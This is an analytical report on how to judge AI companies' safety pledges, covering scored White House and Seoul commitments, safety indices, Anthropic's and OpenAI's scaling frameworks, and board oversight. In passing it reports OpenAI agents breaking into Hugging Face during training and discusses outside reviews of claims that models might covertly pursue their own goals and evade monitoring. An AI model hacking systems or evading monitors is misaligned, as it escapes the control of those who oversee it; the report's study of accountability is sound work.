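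A company with no intention of slowing down can also call for a slowdown on the condition that governments and rivals agree to one, and it takes very little risk if agreement is unlikely. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Suppose a real slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and there is a 5% chance that governments and rivals will agree to one. Calling for it then has an expected cost of $500 million, or less if the company could back out later. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be $5 billion. A conditional call therefore becomes more informative as its conditions come closer to being met, and executives who go quiet at that point will have shown that they did not mean it.

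The terms of a proposed slowdown also matter. Futurism pointed out that a freeze in June would have cemented Anthropic's dominance, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing wouldn't require companies to sacrifice commercial advantage. Letting companies keep their advantage may be a sensible way to get rivals to agree, but it also makes the leader's support for a slowdown weaker evidence of sacrifice than the same support from a company that would be stuck in third place.

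Amodei made one promise that doesn't depend on anybody else. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This applies only if Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely, and only Anthropic can say when that has happened. It differs from the promise Anthropic dropped in February, which was to pause if its safeguards for a particular model fell short. The company could make Amodei's promise worth much more by publishing now which test results or incidents would change its mind.

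## Scoring the pledges that executives sign with governments

When several companies sign the same pledge, an assessor can ask each one the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers have done this for pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Their results are useful now because six companies have until 31 December 2026 to meet the first deadlines under a newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

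### Turning a pledge into a score

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
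- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people understand and benefit from it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They used the pledge's own words to split each commitment into two to seven indicators, 30 in total, and then decided what evidence would satisfy each one. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had met it, and zero if they didn't.

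For example, the seventh commitment includes "empowering trust and safety teams". A company got a point for this if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team but got no point, because its documents did not clearly show that it had given its safety staff any power.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scores are far from arbitrary. The researchers attributed the initial disagreements about whether a company had done what it promised largely to the pledge's ambiguous wording and to differences in how much detail companies published.

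The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Their average for this commitment is 17% in the study's summary but 23% in its detailed results, where Palantir gets full marks that it doesn't get in the summary. Either figure is the lowest of the eight averages. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the promise made little sense for them. Others may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help an attacker. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators for this commitment, so Wang and colleagues thought the others could safely disclose more.

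The researchers traced the wider problem to the design of the pledge. The White House applied the same vague promises to very different companies and set up no system for monitoring the companies' actions or informing the public. The researchers recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, fit each company's business, and require a public report, perhaps after six months.

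### What the points hide

A score based on published evidence measures disclosure. Suppose two companies each make ten promises. The first keeps nine but publishes evidence for only four, and the second keeps six and publishes evidence for all six. The score would be 40% for the first company and 60% for the second, although the first kept more promises.

The 2023 review could easily have denied a point to a company that had kept its pledge. OpenAI got no point for having a programme to detect threats from its own staff, but it may well have had one, since companies have good reasons not to describe such programmes in public. Wang and colleagues accepted that a company could have kept its word without leaving any public evidence. They ignored leaks and press reports, partly so that companies would control their own scores.

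Reviewers can reduce the problem by marking each promise as shown, contradicted or not disclosed. If the second company in the example has admitted breaking its other four promises, it scores 60%. The first company scores between 40% and 100%, and a wider range means that a company has disclosed less. In the 2023 review, by contrast, a zero could mean that the researchers found nothing or that they found something and judged it inadequate.

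A company that publishes a lot can also score too well, because reviewers usually have to take its documents at face value. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. They were stricter with claims that lacked detail. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme fulfilled the promise to reward outside reports, but got no point because it hadn't said that the programme covered its AI systems.

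Scores can also include points for promises that don't apply to a company. The companies averaged 92% for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but several made no such content and received full marks automatically. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. On the 26 indicators that applied to it, Anthropic earned 20 points, or 77% instead of 80%. That difference is small, but four automatic points are a large part of the total for a company that scored only 11.

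The most useful result for judging safety teams is that only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. Both had made safety assessments part of their process for launching a model and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers, did not get the point. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with people who misuse a product, so the result doesn't cover every kind of safety team. But it shows how rarely companies publish evidence that a team has power, even after promising to empower it.

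The scores also can't show whether a company did any of these things because it had signed. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published by FedScoop in November 2024, made the same point. FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their pledges under the incoming Trump administration, and only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally undid the companies' commitments. The text of the commitments said the companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a change of president shouldn't have mattered. But a company loses one reason to keep a voluntary pledge when the government that asked for it leaves office.

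### Who met the Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main promise was to publish a framework for assessing and managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. This promise is much easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because the test is whether a company published a document by a certain day.

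Ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework for severe risks when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies* soon after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing suitable.

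According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined after the summit. Magic had a framework, but 01.AI, Minimax and Nvidia did not. Nvidia later published one. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records new signatories as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so some of the late signatories may have had very little time to meet it.

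Ten out of 16 is 63%, but The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter test and found that most of the 16 had not fully met the commitment. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something. The two reviews are compatible, because METR listed documents and The Midas Project also judged their contents. An assessor should say which test a figure is based on, since a company can pass METR's by publishing a poor framework on time.

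A company can also miss a deadline and then never keep its pledge, with few people noticing. In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

### The AI Safety Index

That recommendation comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices in general. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions. For the latest, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Each expert graded only areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

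Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's C and its 83% in the review of the 2023 White House pledges measure different things. To get a point in that review, a company needed only to show an adequate step towards what it had promised. The institute's experts judged how good a company's practices were by an absolute standard, whether or not it had promised them.

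Some of the index's indicators have little to do with keeping promises. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that kept all its commitments could still lose credit for not endorsing the statement. An assessor who wants to know whether executives keep their word should examine the evidence the institute publishes instead of relying on the overall grade alone.

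The index also rewards disclosure. The institute sent each company a 35-question survey, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that five of the nine replied. Those five took the top five places. Companies with good practices may be more willing to answer questions about them, but answering also gives the experts more to reward, and replying to the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI came fourth in the previous edition, when it answered the survey, but didn't answer this time and fell to seventh. The drop may reflect worse practices, less disclosure, or both.

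The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach because it releases open models that users can download and modify. That might excuse a low mark for some safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework after promising one in Seoul.

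Repeated editions can show when companies go back on their word. The latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. In a one-off review, a company that weakened its pledge may look the same as one that never made a stronger pledge.

### What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries

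None of these reviews compares companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that didn't, so it is hard to know whether pledges change anything. The chemical industry provides a better test, because some companies joined its voluntary programme, others didn't, and American law required both to publish what they released into the environment.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that facilities had to report to the government. They weighted the releases by toxicity and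 compared each facility's total with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Facilities owned by members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than those owned by non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit penalties, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

Companies weren't assigned to the programme at random, and those with the worst reputations may have had the strongest reasons to join, so the study doesn't prove that joining made any of them pollute more. But the cause hardly matters to an outsider deciding which companies to trust, because membership was not a sign that a company would improve faster than its competitors.

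A more recent study shows what happens when pledges fall due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in Nature Climate Change, looked up 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The companies' own reports put them into three groups:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
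| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 31% |

Eight percent of companies admitted missing their targets. If all the companies that stopped reporting also missed theirs, the failure rate is 39%. Some of them may have met their targets without saying so, though companies usually report good results.

Companies faced few consequences for breaking these promises, though they had benefited from making them. The researchers found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant stock market reaction. Yet when companies first announced their targets, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose.

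These percentages don't apply directly to AI, because an emissions target is a number that a company has years to reach, whereas many AI pledges are vague and some take only weeks to carry out. But the study suggests that an assessor who waits for a company to admit that it broke a pledge will miss most of the doubtful cases, so it is better to follow every pledge from the start, as with new safety teams.

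### What six companies signed in September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its central passage, in which each company agrees to four layers of "controls and audits":

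- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release, and that ensure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team, which the company will "empower" to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
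- An independent committee of the board, which oversees the work, receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The text has some strengths. It covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The promise about hacking commits companies to a result, so a single confirmed break-in would be evidence that a company had broken it. The auditor and the board committee also give people outside management a role.

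Trump called the accord only "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quoted Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, who thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

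The day after the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology. As with the emissions targets, the companies could benefit from that confidence immediately, before any of them had done what they pledged.

### The dates set in December

The accord had no deadlines for two months, until 3 December, when officials met the companies and the White House announced some. The companies are to have their teams and auditors in place by 31 December 2026. By the same date they are to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models, according to the statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by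 that date to review the company's compliance with the accord.

These deadlines deserve as careful a reading as the original promises. The accord's first layer consists of working controls, but the companies have agreed only to publish a plan for them in December and to have standards for them in January. The controls themselves have no deadline unless the plans set one. The board committee's date is softer than the others because a company can aim to hold a meeting without holding it.

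The wording of the promise about the team has changed too. In September the companies agreed to "empower" a team, and in December the White House said they would "form" one. "Form" may just be an official's shorthand, and the companies haven't withdrawn the promise to "empower" a team. But a company can form a team just by issuing a memo, so assessors should hold the companies to the September text, which their leaders signed.

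### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't specify how large a team must be, whom it reports to, whether it can delay a model, or whether it must be new. If existing safety teams count, most of the six companies could meet the deadline by giving one a new description.

The accord requires an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word, so a firm with other business ties to the company, as Accenture has to Anthropic, might qualify. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that had almost nothing in common.

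The minimum standards raise a similar problem, because each company may set the standards it is judged against. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the December statement calls the January standards "internal". None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its standards, its auditor's report or its board committee's conclusions.

The promises also fit some signatories better than others, as they did in 2023. Nvidia mainly sells chips, though it also trains models. Google and xAI belong to larger companies, and it isn't clear whether the committee should come from the parent company's board or from a body closer to the people building the models.

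Finally, the accord includes no penalty and appoints nobody to judge whether a company has complied. The government may still provide some oversight, since Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due at about the same time as the January standards and would be a good place to publish what each company has done, though its announced subject is broader than the accord.

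### What the companies' earlier pledges suggest

How these six companies treated earlier pledges is the best guide to how they will treat the accord. The table brings together the three reviews described above, and its third column shows whether a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

| Company | Score on 2023 pledges | Showed it had empowered a team | Seoul framework soon after the deadline | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
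|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | No | Published | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Published | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | No | Published | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | Not yet; published later | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 83% | No | Published | C |
| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | Draft | F |

Five of the six companies had published at least a draft when the Seoul framework fell due, but only one of the five that signed in 2023 had shown that it had empowered a team. The numbers are very small and the tests were different, but the results suggest that most of the companies will announce a team and an auditor by 31 December or soon afterwards, and that few will publish evidence of what the team can do. A missed deadline would therefore be more informative than an announcement made on time.

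xAI's announcement will deserve particular attention. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in June, so a well-staffed one would be a visible change. Anthropic and OpenAI already have many safety researchers, so if either announces a team, it could be describing what it already had. To measure the accord's effect, it would help to record now which teams, auditors and board committees each company had before 29 September.

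### Evidence that a promised team is more than a name

The next table lists what an assessor could look for. The middle column gives evidence that a company kept its pledge on time, and the last column evidence that keeping it made a difference, which will usually take longer to appear.

| Promise and date | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December 2026 | The name of its head, the number of full-time staff, a written description of its powers, and whether it is new | A problem the team found, what the company changed as a result, and how long this took |
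| Outside auditor, 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, its other business with the company, and what it may examine and publish | A published report that says which controls failed and what the company removed from the text |
| Roadmap for controls, 31 December 2026 | A public list of controls with a date for each | The auditor's confirmation that the controls were working on those dates |
| Minimum standards, 31 January 2027 | The text of the standards, with results that would count as failing | A model or internal system that failed and that the company held back or fixed |
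| Board committee meeting, 31 January 2027 (an aim) | The members' names, their ties to management, and the date of the meeting | A summary of what the committee told executives to fix and whether they did |

A company has good reasons to keep some of this private. A full list of security controls could help attackers, and a small company might not want to name everyone on its team. These reasons don't apply to the team's size, the name of its head, the date of a board meeting or the name of an auditor, so withholding those is harder to excuse than withholding how the company guards its model weights.

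An assessor should mark each cell as shown, contradicted or not disclosed, and then ask the company about every cell marked not disclosed. This avoids the main weakness of the 2023 review. Suppose a company names its team and auditor on time, publishes no standards, and says nothing about its board. It has shown that it met two of the five promises. The assessor should not report the other three as broken, but should keep track of them, because most of the emissions targets that companies didn't report meeting simply disappeared.

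The assessor should fill in the middle column at the start of January and again at the start of February. The end of March would be a good time for a first look at the last column, because it is six months after the signing, when Wang and colleagues suggested that companies should report on their pledges. A team formed in December may not have found anything serious by March, so an empty cell then means little. If the team is still there a year later and the company still can't name anything that changed because of it, the assessor will have good reason to think that the company formed the team without empowering it.

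## Checking whether a promise is fixed in company policy or board powers

An executive can make a promise in one interview and drop it in the next. If the company writes the promise into a policy, or gives a board committee the power to enforce it, someone else may have to agree before it changes. How much this helps depends on who can change the promise, how much notice they must give, who decides whether the company has kept it, and who can act if it hasn't.

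| Form | Who can change it | Notice | Who decides whether the company kept it | Who can act if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's statement | The executive | None | The executive | The board, if it cares to |
| Safety framework | Executives, sometimes with the board's approval | Whatever the framework promises | Usually executives | The board, and staff who complain to it |
| Board power | The directors, or whoever chooses them | Often none | The directors | The directors, who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive |
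| Agreement with an attorney general | Both sides together | Whatever the agreement specifies | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The last two columns matter most. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. A company that publishes a safety framework partly meets the first condition but may have done nothing to meet the other two.

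### How a capability threshold creates a duty

A safety framework consists mainly of promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, covered models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had to test a model fully if its training represented four times the effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more chips) of the last fully tested model, or after six months of smaller improvements. Testers had to use versions without the usual safety training, because an attacker might find a way around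 it.

Staff then wrote a report arguing that the model fell short of the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If these weren't ready, Anthropic had to find temporary measures that were just as strong or withdraw the model, and it could not train anything as capable until the security measures were in place.

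To comply with this duty, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and it activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

But the company ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rules. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version of the policy, it extended the interval to six months because short deadlines had produced rushed tests. The delay was minor and Anthropic disclosed it, but the example shows that the company could loosen a requirement after missing it.

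### The pause that Anthropic dropped

In the first version of the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic removed that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the last version before 3.0 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

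| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that keep the risk acceptable | To keep existing protections, publish safety goals and report on risk; many stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry |
| If protections aren't ready | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider pausing" |
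| If a rival is careless | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic may go ahead, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who tell the board and the Trust before going ahead | The same two people, who tell the board and the Trust promptly after approving a risk report |
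| Notice of changes to the policy | Publication before a change takes effect | Publication on or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what its policy calls a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither covers a close race in which a competitor is careless, the situation people worry about most. In that case, Anthropic has promised only to think hard about pausing.

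The old promise, however, was weaker than it looked, because its most important condition was missing from the main text. In footnote 17 of version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, this exception applied in 2023 only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but the second version of the policy broadened it to cover ordinary competition.

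In a post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found the thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the protections that later thresholds would require might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined these protections so that they were easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

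Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would mean an expensive pause. Anthropic loses less by admitting it under the new policy, so its risk reports may be more honest.

They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have caused an outcry and publishing a worrying report won't. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, is less forgiving and treats the change as a matter of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, now considers the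 original strategy of making specific commitments a mistake, but he was not at Anthropic when the company made them.

Both sides have a point. Anthropic's reasons make the rewrite a sensible choice for a company in a race, but they don't restore the value of the earlier promise to someone who took a job or supported the company because of it. Anthropic could have reduced that loss without giving up much. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

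Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic wasn't avoiding the subject, since it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it shortly before it falls due.

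Anthropic has since amended the policy four more times, in April (twice), May and July. Not all of the changes loosened it; one April version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews. The July version narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration and let Anthropic share fully unredacted risk reports with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. To keep track of a framework, an assessor needs to save each version and compare the wording, including the footnotes.

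### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar exception. OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before April 2025, according to Fortune, OpenAI said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Now it can sell a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development.

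OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this exception. The company would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's exception is tighter on paper than Anthropic's old footnote, because it requires a rival to have released something, while Anthropic's applied if a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also promises to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether the overall risk has grown, and it would make those judgements while losing customers to that rival.

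A framework can also fail because the company hasn't written the part it needs. OpenAI's framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, because the company planned to add them before any model became that capable. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had given its model Astra a Critical rating for hacking without first updating the framework. OpenAI therefore had to improvise, pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it prepared a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the changes. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

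So the threshold did slow OpenAI down, at some expense, but it didn't define in advance how safe a model had to be. A company that sets its standard after seeing the model can choose one that the model will pass.

Which document a promise is in also matters. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but only the Frontier Governance Framework carries legal penalties. Not For Private Gain found that the Frontier Governance Framework omits the promise to stop developing a Critical model and largely covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. A promise about models still inside the company is therefore likely to be in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can break without legal penalties.

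### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Much of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden flaws in their goals, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably stop much of the harm if they did have such flaws.

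On 20 October METR published an assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

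This is more useful than knowing only that METR agreed with Anthropic. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and Anthropic releases a better model every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, since they began before METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Anthropic deserves credit for that, given how critical they were, but reviewers who need the company's permission to publish can't guarantee that their next review will also appear uncut.

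A second review shows why it matters who applies a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under version 3.4, AI can cross the threshold for automated research by doubling the rate of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR estimated the recent rate at Anthropic to be about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that the threshold had probably been crossed by then.

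The estimate is so close to the threshold that reasonable people could disagree about whether the model has crossed it. But the policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has, and Anthropic's public report leaves out important information. Anthropic has invited reviewers voluntarily, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand a review. A better rule would also require a review if an outside evaluator finds that a model has crossed the threshold.

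### A board that used its power and lost

Both companies rely on their directors to restrain executives who ignore the frameworks. OpenAI's directors tried to restrain their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors clearly had the power to dismiss Sam Altman, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote. Yet within five days of dismissing him, the directors had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

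More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Sam Altman, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had said little about their reasons, so staff who might have sympathised had no basis for supporting them. No court overturned the firing, but if the directors had held firm, they might have ended up in charge of a company with almost no staff.

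This was not a direct test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the breakdown of trust is hard to separate from safety, since directors can't oversee safety without accurate information.

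For any formal power, an assessor should ask how people who dislike its use could respond. Dismissing a popular chief executive unites staff and investors against the board, while delaying a model by a few weeks harms them much less. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified about the committee's two formal requests for delays and said it had met no pushback. This suggests a modest power may be easier to use than a drastic one, although a committee that asked for very little wouldn't meet resistance either.

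### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake in the company some control over it. Under the design it announced in 2023, the trustees choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anyone relying on the Trust should therefore look up in Anthropic's share prospectus how large that majority must be and who holds enough votes to reach it.

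The Trust has a smaller role under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly. They can request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. They can also block a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. This is their strongest power under the policy because it applies when competition is most likely to tempt the company. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and could avoid the veto by deciding that the comparison with rivals played only a minor role.

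The board must consult the Trust on changes to the policy itself but doesn't need its approval. The trustees therefore couldn't have used the policy to stop Anthropic from dropping the pause. Anthropic didn't mention their advice in its announcement of version 3.0. The trustees could in principle respond to a change they disliked by choosing different directors, but that is the kind of drastic power that failed at OpenAI.

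### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

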